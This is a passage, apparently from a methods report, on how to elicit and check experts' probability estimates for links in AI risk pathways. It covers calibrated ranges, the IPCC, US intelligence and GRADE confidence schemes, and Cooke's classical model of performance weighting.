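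The assumed shape of the distribution matters less when the conversion is small. In experiments by Mandel and colleagues, people were on average about 74% confident that their ranges contained the true value. Converting a 74% range to an 80% range widens it by 8% if the distribution is assumed to be flat and by 14% if it is assumed to be a bell curve. Mandel and colleagues assumed a flat distribution, and their converted 80% ranges contained the true value only 62% to 67% of the time. Assuming a bell curve would probably not have raised that to 80%.

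Rescaling can also produce impossible values. If an expert gives a best guess of 5% for a rare step, with a 50% range from 1% to 20%, the formula puts the lower end of the 90% range at −2.2%. The analyst can cut the range off at zero, but then the flat distribution no longer justifies calling it a 90% range.

Hemming and colleagues warn that the IDEA questions were meant to collect a best guess and bounds, not a full distribution. The wording doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, and they had no standard, tested way to fit a curve to the answers. An analyst can avoid some of the guesswork by asking experts whether they accept their rescaled ranges. This would also help because people are better at judging ranges than producing them.

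Even with the right shape, rescaling works only if the stated coverage is accurate. If an expert's "50%" ranges contain the truth only 35% of the time, the converted ranges will also be too narrow. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron interprets the research as suggesting that no mathematical correction for narrow ranges will work consistently, but that some psychological methods might help a lot.

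### Self-confidence as a weight

An analyst combining several experts' estimates might want to give more weight to the most confident experts. Suppose experts F and G estimate assisted success at 30% and 50%, and rate their own confidence at 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. A simple average gives 40%, while weighting by confidence gives about 43%. Weighting improves the estimate only if G's higher rating reflects better knowledge rather than boldness.

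Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend weighting experts only by their past performance on similar tasks, which organisers can measure with seed questions. In support, they cite earlier work that derived weights from self-ratings, peer ratings or citation counts, including a 2011 study of expert status by Mark Burgman and colleagues. They report that this study found no correlation between the quality of experts' judgements and either their credentials or peer recommendations.

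Measured reasoning ability only weakly predicts accuracy. Mandel and colleagues gave members of the public a short reasoning test, and those with higher scores made smaller errors. But the correlations were about 0.2 to 0.28, so the scores accounted for between 4% and 8% of the variation in accuracy. A general reasoning test may predict even less among specialists, who probably differ less in ability.

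Stated coverage can still affect the combined answer without changing anyone's weight. Suppose F gives a range of 20% to 40% with 50% coverage, and G gives 40% to 60% with 90% coverage. The flat method rescales F's range to 12% to 48% at 90% coverage. Averaging the ends of the two ranges then gives 26% to 54%, compared with 30% to 50% if the analyst ignores coverage. F's lower coverage widens the combined range, but F and G still influence the best guess equally, and it stays at 40%.

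Giving experts equal weight is a sensible default when there are no track records. Park and Budescu reanalysed data from two earlier studies (one was Soll and Klayman's) and found that combining people's ranges with simple rules, such as averaging or taking the median, can reduce overconfidence. When Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol, pooled judgements almost always outperformed individual ones (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018).

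### Applying the question to a causal link

These experiments show that a separate coverage question can improve the calibration of ranges for quantities and events. They did not test whether it improves estimates of the strength of causal links.

Even well-calibrated ranges for the success rates with and without assistance don't determine how uncertain the gain from assistance is. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges are 20% to 40% without assistance and 40% to 60% with it. The best guess for the gain is 20 percentage points, and if the expert's errors about the two rates are independent and follow bell curves, its 90% range is about 6 to 34 points. But the main unknown may be how well defended the targets are, which could shift both rates by the same amount. The gain would then be exactly 20 points, however wide the two ranges were. An analyst who needs to know how uncertain the gain is should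 therefore ask the four questions about the gain itself, as the number of extra successes in 100 attempts, and allow negative answers.

Ranges are also harder to interpret for one-off events. An expert can sensibly be 90% sure that a success rate over many attempts lies between two values, because the rate is a frequency. The chance that losing control of a particular AI system would lead to a catastrophe isn't a frequency, because the situation won't repeat. A range around it would express the expert's confidence in their own degree of belief. To avoid asking for this, IDEA uses a different three-step question for single events, which asks for a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best guess. For such links, the standard protocol therefore doesn't ask how confident experts are in their ranges, which is the separate question whose benefits Speirs-Bridge and colleagues measured.

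Hanea and colleagues recommend asking experts for bounds on a one-off probability because this may make them think harder, but they would put only the best guess into the model. They call the idea that bounds improve the best guess "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition", and in 2021 they knew of no experiment designed to compare the different ways of asking for probabilities and quantities. Their review also covers the conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks.

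### The cost of extra questions

Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation, to avoid tiring the experts. With four answers to each question, each expert gives 60 to 80 numbers a day. If the organiser asked for the success rate with and without AI at every link, a pathway of ten links would take a full day. Filling in the 1,024 entries for a variable with ten parents would take more than 50 days.

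The recommended limit comes from practical experience. Some organisers report asking many more questions in a day, according to Hanea and colleagues, who as of 2021 knew of no study that had measured how the number of questions affects the quality of the answers.

The experiments by Mandel and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the four-step question is demanding. In the first two, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or incoherent, for example because the best guess lay outside the range. In the third, this share fell to 11%. The researchers had moved the task to the start of a long survey, which could have reduced fatigue. But they had also added a stricter attention test and reminders about how the answers should fit together, so the cause of the improvement isn't clear.

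Mandel and colleagues argue that organisers who mainly want more accurate best guesses could use the extra time differently. In an earlier study by the same team, people answered four logically related probability questions, and the researchers adjusted the answers to make them consistent. Accuracy improved by 0.96 standard deviations, compared with 0.285 for putting the best guess last. The gap is large, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different.

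The analyst could also use related questions to catch the baseline error described earlier, in which an expert asked for the success rate of attackers without AI gives the rate for all attackers instead. If half of all attackers use AI, success rates of 50% with it and 40% without it imply 45% overall. An expert who gives those two rates but puts the overall rate at 40% has made a mistake, and the analyst can ask where.

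## Climate, intelligence and medical assessments that report both

In the four-step question, experts say how likely their own range is to contain the truth, but organisations that assess evidence for governments and doctors usually want an estimate accompanied by a rating of how good its basis is. Climate scientists, US intelligence analysts and medical reviewers have given such ratings for well over a decade, so their experience shows how people use and understand them.

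### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2010 guidance gives authors a likelihood scale and a confidence scale. The likelihood scale has ten terms, each for a range of probabilities. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100% and "virtually certain" 99% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so an author who doubts a model's result of "very likely" can report "likely" instead.

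The confidence scale has five steps, from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a confidence level. Robust evidence with high agreement deserves the most confidence, but the guidance doesn't assign a level to each of the nine combinations. It also warns authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

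Under the rules reproduced in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), the scale an author should use depends on how much scientists know. Authors who know the direction of an effect but not its size should give a confidence level if they can, and no likelihood. Authors who can give a probability should already have high or very high confidence, and needn't mention it. As a result, authors tend to report only a confidence level for poorly understood effects and only a likelihood for well understood ones.

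An AI risk model needs a number for the strength of every link. If experts were sure that AI assistance helps attackers but couldn't tell by how much, they could follow IPCC practice and write "with high confidence" that assistance raises attackers' success. The analyst would then have their existence confidence, but still no link strength to put into the model.

### How climate scientists use the two scales

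In practice, confidence has largely displaced the other ratings. It accounted for 79% of the uncertainty terms in the summary for policymakers of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, and for 94% and 98.5% in the summaries of its 2019 reports on land and on the oceans. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but made up at most 1.5% of the terms in any of these summaries. Findings with low ratings also nearly disappeared. Authors said in interviews that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists know. Leaving out weak findings may suit a summary, but a risk analyst can't assess a pathway without including its weakest link.

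A single confidence level also hides the reason for doubt. "Medium confidence" might mean that scientists agree but have little evidence, or that they have plenty of evidence but disagree about it. For the attack step, more trials would help if there is little evidence, but if the existing trials disagree, it would be better to find out why.

The interviewees, 12 authors from the two 2019 reports and two IPCC officials, also understood the scales differently. Most treated confidence as a translation of the evidence and agreement ratings, but two thought it also expressed how far authors were personally willing to stand behind a finding. Most regarded a likelihood as the output of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence as a judgement of whether to believe it. One thought "very confident" and "very likely" meant much the same thing. Some teams added the ratings only after they had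 written most of the text.

Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports. Although 346 opened the survey, fewer answered each question. Familiarity with the guidance varied by field. Of the 16 physical scientists who answered, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers. When the survey described evidence as robust but agreement as low, 14% declined to give any confidence level, but only 3% declined when both were high.

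The scientists also saw likelihood terms paired with confidence levels and gave the range of probabilities they thought each pair represented. Kause and colleagues counted a range as correct if it fell within the official one:

| Statement | Official range for the likelihood term | Scientists' ranges that fell within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
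| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

With medium confidence, the ranges were about three points wider and their ends moved towards 50%. So the scientists let the confidence level change the probability, much as students in the headache experiments let their doubts lower their strength ratings, which again risks double counting.

The scoring makes the medium-confidence answers look worse than they are. A scientist who reads "likely, medium confidence" as 60% to 90% is sensibly allowing for weaker evidence, but the scoring counts that as wrong. The guidance also reserves likelihoods for findings with high confidence. Allowing for weaker evidence doesn't explain the answers to the high-confidence statements, where at least half the ranges still fell outside the official ones. These scientists write the reports, so other readers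 are unlikely to do better.

### The intelligence rule against mixing them

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must express likelihood with one of seven terms. Five of them resemble IPCC terms but cover different ranges:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
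| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The other two are "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) and "almost certain" (95% to 99%). If an AI risk report used words like these without numbers, readers from the two fields would interpret them differently. People within one field also disagree about what the words mean, but research on IPCC terms suggests that printing the numerical range beside each word reduces the disagreement.

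Analysts can base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their own understanding of the topic. The directive doesn't define low, moderate or high confidence, but it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that the group will probably attack" could mean that an attack is improbable, or that it is probable but the sources are poor. Under the rule, an analyst would write that the group will probably attack, then explain in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one informant.

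This rule came from readers' complaints. The National Intelligence University trains US intelligence staff, and a paper it completed in 2019, NIU (2024), traces the history. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving the probability of a judgement as a percentage and confidence in the sources as a letter, but soon stopped. In 2002 an intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, without explaining the phrase. After that estimate proved wrong, Congress required reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. Senior readers still found the confidence statements confusing, so in 2013 a deputy director ordered that the most prominent products give likelihood and confidence in separate statements. This became the general rule in 2015.

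Confusion remained even with separate sentences, because agencies agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them. Some considered only the quality of sources, while others also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk that an adversary was deceiving them. NIU also describes an apparent tendency to choose "moderate" for most products, and a rating shared by nearly every judgement gives readers very little information.

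### Three questions in place of one confidence level

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, propose replacing the single confidence level with three judgements: how reliable the available evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much the analyst's answer might change with further study. They define reliability as how little the conclusion depends on what the analyst believed beforehand.

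An estimate can be imprecise and still be unlikely to change with more research. Estimates of the chance of a war between two great powers within a decade are largely speculative, and reasonable people will disagree about them. But another month of research would hardly change the answer, so there is little reason to postpone a decision. For the attack step, expert B's estimate would change a lot after 20 trials. If no one can run any trials, the estimate is just as imprecise but won't change, and a developer gains nothing by waiting.

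To see whether these distinctions affect decisions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 officers and officials at the US National War College. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. The text then described the analysts' evidence as scant or plentiful, their disagreement as minimal or significant, and their estimate as likely or unlikely to change with more investigation. The researchers assigned each detail at random so they could measure its effect separately.

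The probability, the amount of disagreement and the scope for change all affected support for action. The effect of reliable evidence was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The scope for change had the largest effect on respondents' willingness to wait for more information. On a seven-point scale, that willingness averaged over 5 when more study could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When more study was unlikely to change it, willingness averaged 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they didn't.

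These readers noticed the extra information and mostly used it sensibly. But the scenarios spelled out each judgement in plain words, which are much clearer than the "moderate confidence" that agencies print. There was also no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the information led to better decisions.

Friedman and Zeckhauser then tested whether people can produce such judgements. They asked 1,000 members of the public to estimate probabilities for ten political questions each, and to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed with three statements about every estimate: that they could defend it with reliable information, that reasonable people could disagree with it, and that further study could change it. People gave all three statements the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart. The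 differences also followed a pattern. For example, respondents thought they had unusually good evidence about Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 presidential election, but also that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

Consistent distinctions like these can't be random noise, but they could still be wrong. Nobody checked whether forecasts with higher evidence ratings were more accurate, or whether the answers people expected to change did change after more study.

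### Certainty of evidence in medicine

Of the three schemes, the one used in medicine, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), is the closest to a rating for a risk pathway, because medical reviewers use it to rate causal claims. They report the size of a treatment's effect on a particular outcome and separately rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. For the blood-pressure drugs described earlier, a GRADE table could show the risk ratio, the number of strokes prevented in each group of patients, and the certainty rating.

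Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high", and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that doesn't match the question directly, imprecise estimates, and signs that some results went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the remaining biases would have hidden an effect rather than created one.

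Written criteria appear to help raters agree. In a 2013 study by Reem Mustafa and colleagues, 10 students with only brief training and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with the GRADE criteria. Agreement between two raters, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Some of this large gain may have come from looking at the evidence again, because everyone used the criteria second.

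Agreement doesn't make certainty ratings informative, though. If they are informative, estimates with high ratings should change less as new studies arrive. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested this in 2016, using a US version of GRADE. They chose medical questions that had eventually received high-quality evidence and prepared 160 documents representing weaker or stronger stages of that evidence. Professional reviewers rated each document, and the researchers checked whether its estimate matched the eventual one.

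The ratings predicted stability only slightly better than chance. Given one estimate that held up and one that didn't, the ratings would correctly identify the stable one 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Highly rated estimates were less stable than users of the scheme expected, and poorly rated ones were more stable. The sample may have made weak evidence look more reliable than it is, because it included only questions that researchers later settled with good trials. Early estimates could be less trustworthy for questions that never attract such trials. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an evidence rating as a measured probability of being right.

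GRADE would also need changes before analysts could use it for AI risk. A randomised trial in which volunteers attack a test network would start at "high" and lose a level or more because the volunteers aren't criminals and the network isn't a real target. Links in biological attacks would mostly get "very low", which would be fair but wouldn't help an analyst choose between them. The rating also covers imprecision, so an analyst who widens an expert's already wide range because of a low GRADE rating may be counting the same uncertainty twice.

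### Whether confidence and likelihood overlap

Critics of separate ratings argue that the confidence rating has no clear meaning of its own. On one common view, a probability is a degree of belief, so confidence in a claim is the same thing as its probability. NIU makes the more practical objection that analysts use the same considerations, such as the quality of sources, to arrive at both ratings. It gives an invented example in which analysts judge that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement, and it calls the combination nonsensical.

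A US intelligence briefing in 2007 came close to combining a high probability with low confidence. Analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but Michael Hayden, then the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that he could offer this judgement only with low confidence, because the analysts had found no other parts of such a programme. Hayden recalls that Bush decided against a strike because his policy required an imminent threat, which was hard to claim on that basis.

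Whether the pairing makes sense depends on what confidence means. If low confidence means that there is little direct evidence, Hayden's statement makes sense, because analysts can be nearly certain from background knowledge alone. A doctor, for example, can be nearly certain that a patient doesn't have a rare disease before running any tests.

If low confidence means that the estimate could easily change, NIU is nearly right. Suppose an analyst gives an invasion a 97% chance. The probabilities that the analyst might hold after further study must average 97%, or the analyst should already have a different estimate. The chance of ending up at 50% or lower can then be at most:

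(1 − 0.97) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.06

An analyst who says 50% faces no such limit, and may expect further study to settle the question completely or to leave the estimate unchanged. Asking separately how much an estimate could change is therefore most informative when the probability is near 50%. The limit also matters little for a link strength such as expert B's, which is far from either end of its scale.

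### A decision rule that uses confidence

The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill answer the charge of vagueness by specifying how confidence should affect decisions. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), they attach confidence levels to ranges of probability. With the same evidence, an assessor can be more confident in a wider range, so a full assessment consists of several nested ranges. Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence, so the decision-maker should consider a wider range.

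Suppose an assessor gives these ranges for the chance that an assisted attack succeeds:

| Confidence | Range |
|---|---|
| Medium | 45–55% |
| High | 35–65% |
| Very high | 20–80% |

A small company expects one attack, which would cost it $10,000 if it succeeded. A safeguard that would certainly stop the attack costs $6,000. The company decides that medium confidence is enough for a choice of this size, and it cautiously compares the options by their worst expected results within the range. Without the safeguard, the worst expected loss is 0.55 × $10,000 = $5,500. This is less than the safeguard's $6,000 price, so the company doesn't buy the safeguard.

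A large company faces the same choice with every figure a thousand times larger. It requires high confidence because much more is at stake. Its worst expected loss is 0.65 × $10 million = $6.5 million, so it pays $6 million for the safeguard. An analyst who used only the best guess of 50% would have advised both companies against buying, since the expected losses of $5,000 and $5 million are below the safeguard's price in each case.

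Standard decision theory doesn't support the large company's choice. As Friedman and Zeckhauser note, the theory treats a well-supported 50% and a speculative 50% alike, and most decision theorists think it is a mistake to pay extra to avoid ambiguity. If the chance really is 50% on average, the company spends $6 million to avoid an average loss of $5 million. The standard theory can already allow for the possibility that a $10 million loss might ruin the company, by counting ruin as worse than the dollars lost, so that possibility is not a reason to depart from the theory. A better defence is that the assessor may have no good reason to settle on 50% rather than 60%, and the rule doesn't require a choice between them, because it only needs confidence levels to be ranked and doesn't need a probability for each range.

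Under this rule, somebody still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, and that choice can determine the outcome. If the large company had accepted medium confidence, it would not have bought the safeguard. Two assessors who set their "high confidence" ranges by different standards would also lead the company to different decisions from the same evidence.

Kause and colleagues see a conflict between this proposal and their survey, in which scientists gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. But both responses are reasonable. An assessor with a given body of evidence becomes more confident by widening the range, whereas a scientist who reads "likely" with a lower confidence level imagines weaker evidence and so expects a wider range. Assessors therefore have to explain whether "high confidence" describes the evidence or the range.

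### Trying out a second rating for AI risk

Thousands of climate and medical findings carry separate ratings, so collecting them for a few dozen AI risk links is clearly feasible. For each of ten links, an organiser could ask the four-step question about the gain and add Friedman and Zeckhauser's three statements. Each expert would then give 70 answers, which is about a day's work by the limits discussed earlier.

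The harder task is getting raters and readers to understand the ratings the same way, which organisers could test before using the ratings in a model. Two groups of experts could rate the same evidence about the attack step, once with a bare scale from low to high and once with written criteria, as in Mustafa's study but with the order varied. Policymakers could then read the ratings and write down the range of success rates they expect. If a lower evidence rating leads them to lower their estimate of the link's strength as well as widen the range, the wording needs to change. Organisers could also repeat the questions after the next round of model evaluations and check whether the estimates with low ratings moved more than the others. Because AI models change quickly, this test might take months, while medical reviewers often wait years for new trials.

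## How expert estimates are checked against outcomes

A new trial can show whether an estimate was right, but it can't directly show the strength of a causal link. If an attacker succeeds with AI assistance, nobody can rerun the same attempt without it, so one success doesn't show whether the attacker needed it. Measuring the effect of assistance requires comparing many attempts made with it to many made without it.

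### What a trial can show about a link

Suppose researchers run 200 attempts at the attack step and randomly choose 100 to get AI assistance. Fifty of the assisted attempts succeed, compared with 30 of the unassisted ones. The observed gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 33. Expert A had predicted a gain of 15 to 25 points, and expert B had predicted anything from a loss of 10 to a gain of 50. The result fits both predictions, so we can't tell from it whether A was justified in giving the narrower range. Measuring the gain to within 5 points would take about 700 attempts in each group. With only 20 in each, the interval would be about −10 to 50, which is as wide as B's range.

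Records of real attacks cost less than trials, but they may become less useful. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks without AI to become harder to get as attackers increasingly use AI in ways outsiders can't easily see. Analysts would then have to recruit people for a trial to get a baseline. A single later event is even weaker evidence, because if an expert gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and it happens, the expert may have been wrong or just unlucky.

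Organisers can get round part of this problem by testing each expert on quantities whose true values they can check. They then use the results to decide how much weight to give that expert's estimate of the link.

### Scoring experts on seed questions

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known method for checking expert estimates against outcomes. It starts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a study of food poisoning in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

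For each question, experts usually give three values. They think the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. The outer two values therefore mark a 90% range. Here are the results of ten seed questions for two invented experts, H and J:

| Where the true value fell | Expected if well calibrated | Expert H | Expert J |
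|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest value | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the middle and highest values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the highest value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

H's ranges contain the truth eight times in ten and J's five times, the usual rate for overconfident people. To turn these counts into a calibration score, the analyst measures how far they are from the expected ones:

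mismatch = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in row i, and pᵢ is the share that should be there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The mismatch is 0.89 for H and 10.6 for J. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the expert's being scored. The standard chi-squared approximation gives scores of 0.83 for H and 0.014 for J.

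The model also has an information score, which penalises wide ranges. It measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a background distribution, which in this example spreads the probability evenly over a scale from 0 to 100. If H's three values are typically 30, 50 and 70, and J's are 45, 50 and 55, the scores are:

H: 0.10 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.30) + 0.90 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.55

J: 0.10 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.45) + 0.90 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.76

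Multiplying each expert's two scores gives about 0.46 for H and 0.025 for J, so H gets 95% of the weight and J 5%. J's answers are three times as informative, but H's calibration score is about sixty times as high. The model can also drop experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff, which is set to give the best combined result. With a cutoff of 0.05, J would get no weight. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' distributions for the questions with no known answer.

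In a common variant of the classical model, the analyst recalculates the information score for each question, so an expert who gives an unusually wide range loses influence on that question only. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) points out that this lets experts lower their own weight where they feel less sure. A narrow range still gets little weight if the expert's record is poor, so the method does not take experts' self-confidence on trust. According to *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, the organisers of a study of melting ice sheets asked experts to rate their own expertise and confidence, but left those ratings out of the analysis and used the classical model instead.

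*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. But calibration scores can make a modest difference between experts look enormous. H's score is sixty times J's, although H's ranges contained only three more of the correct answers, and the ratio would grow if both experts continued to capture answers at the same rates over more questions.

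Organisers can use the model for causal links if they ask about frequencies. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a paper on obstetric fistula (an injury from childbirth), describes asking experts for quantities that somebody could in principle observe, such as the rate of long-term disability in a given group of patients. For the attack step, a good seed question would be what share of assisted attackers succeeded in a similar trial that has not yet reported its results.

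### Whether the weights work on new questions

Any weighting scheme looks good on the questions used to set its weights. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when tested on those same questions. A fair test needs other questions, but the true values of the quantities analysts care about rarely become known. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, which holds back some of the seed questions (those with known answers) when setting the weights. With ten seed questions, they can set the weights using eight, score the combined answers on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

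Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring better in at least 42 studies would be about two in ten million.

That success came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The performance-weighted answer was more informative, though, and Cooke and colleagues estimate that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. An analyst choosing between two safeguards may find the narrower ranges worth the lower calibration score, but a developer who must show that a risk stays below a limit might prefer the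 wider ranges.

Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. These tests left out one seed question at a time. Cooke objects that this puts performance weights at a disadvantage, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in predicting the answer to it. The objection is sound, although Cooke devised the model he is defending. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse a limited set of expert answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

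The advantage of performance weights also depends on who is on the panel. They improved the combined score by a factor of 2.1 on average when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and by 1.2 when that expert's score was lower. A panel on an unfamiliar kind of AI risk may not include anyone that well calibrated.

### Whether differences between experts are luck

Expert H may have performed well by chance. Cooke and colleagues call the general form of this doubt the random expert hypothesis, which holds that experts on a panel perform differently because of chance disturbances during the elicitation, not because of lasting differences between them.

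Researchers tested whether the differences between experts' scores were due to chance. For each seed question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers, so that each scrambled "expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. If the differences were due to chance, the best scrambled expert should do about as well as the best real one, and the scores should be about as spread out. The probability that chance alone would produce the differences in the real panels ranged from about one in a million to one in a trillion, depending on the measure.

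This is strong evidence that some experts consistently do better than others across the questions in a session. It doesn't show that their advantage lasts until the next session, since a tired expert may do badly on every question that day. It also doesn't show whether the advantage comes from better best guesses or better ranges. An expert who habitually gives very narrow ranges will have a consistently poor calibration score even with excellent best guesses. Knowing about this habit is still useful for a risk model, because it would probably also affect that expert's range for a causal link.

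Cooke and colleagues regard the random expert hypothesis as the assumption behind equal weights, since shuffling answers among the experts doesn't change an equally weighted result. But an analyst can reject the hypothesis and still use equal weights, because good seed questions take effort to find and ten of them may be too few to show reliably which experts are better.

### What ranges add to the combined best guess

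The same data can be used to test whether asking for ranges improves the best guess. Analysts who have only best guesses usually average them, but with ranges they can average the experts' whole distributions and take the median of the result. For the salmonella question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

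Across 570 predictions, the typical error of the averaged medians was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted ones. Cooke and colleagues describe these differences as improvements of 46% and 65%, which correspond to reductions in error of about 32% and 39%.

That benefit is substantial, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from information about precision. A few huge guesses can pull an average far from the truth, and taking the median of the best guesses would limit their effect without asking anyone for a range. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors of expert point forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning enormous errors are much more frequent than a bell curve would predict, so averaging more experts may not make the average more stable. All the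 experts in the 49 studies also gave ranges, so the data can't show whether giving a range changed anybody's median.

The result also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' ranges. If one expert gives 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability across both experts' ranges. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends a common and "rather severe mistake". The earlier example used that method to get 26% to 54% for experts F and G, so that range was probably too narrow.

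### Judgements about dependence

Seed questions of this kind test one quantity at a time. Assessing a risk pathway also requires judging how its links depend on each other, and an expert who does well on single quantities might do badly at this.

An organiser can score a judgement about dependence by comparing the correlation an expert gives, rₑ, with the one that later data show, rₒ. One suitable measure, based on the Hellinger distance between two bell-curve distributions, is:

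score = 1 − √(1 − [(1 − rₑ²)(1 − rₒ²)]^¼ ÷ √(1 − [(rₑ + rₒ) ÷ 2]²))

If the observed correlation is 0.5, an expert who said 0.5 scores 1. One who said the quantities were unrelated scores 0.80, and one who said 0.9 scores 0.63.

Getting enough data to check these estimates is difficult. If an organiser compares 20 AI models on two hacking tasks and finds a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so either an expert who said 0.1 or one who said 0.7 could be right. Checking dependence among three or more links at once would take even more data.

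Software can help people reason about dependence once they have the numbers. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested BARD, a system that small teams use to build a Bayesian network together through a form of the Delphi method. They randomly assigned 256 people either to teams using BARD or to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods sufficient to solve the problems.

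Over five weeks, participants worked on three problems. One included evidence from sources that could share the same error, so that a second report added less than it seemed to. Another required "explaining away", in which finding one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. Markers gave points for correct answers and for the reasons behind them:

| Problem | Points available | Average for individuals | Average for BARD teams |
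|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Explaining away, before the difficulty | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Explaining away, with the difficulty | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Dependent evidence, before the difficulty | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Dependent evidence, with the difficulty | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The teams did much better on all three problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. But they also collaborated, used the BARD software, had different training and were given a report template, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these. In an earlier experiment, individuals using BARD outperformed other individuals by 0.8 standard deviations, so the software probably accounts for some of the benefit. About half the participants in each group of the later experiment dropped out, although Korb and colleagues give reasons to think this didn't cause the difference.

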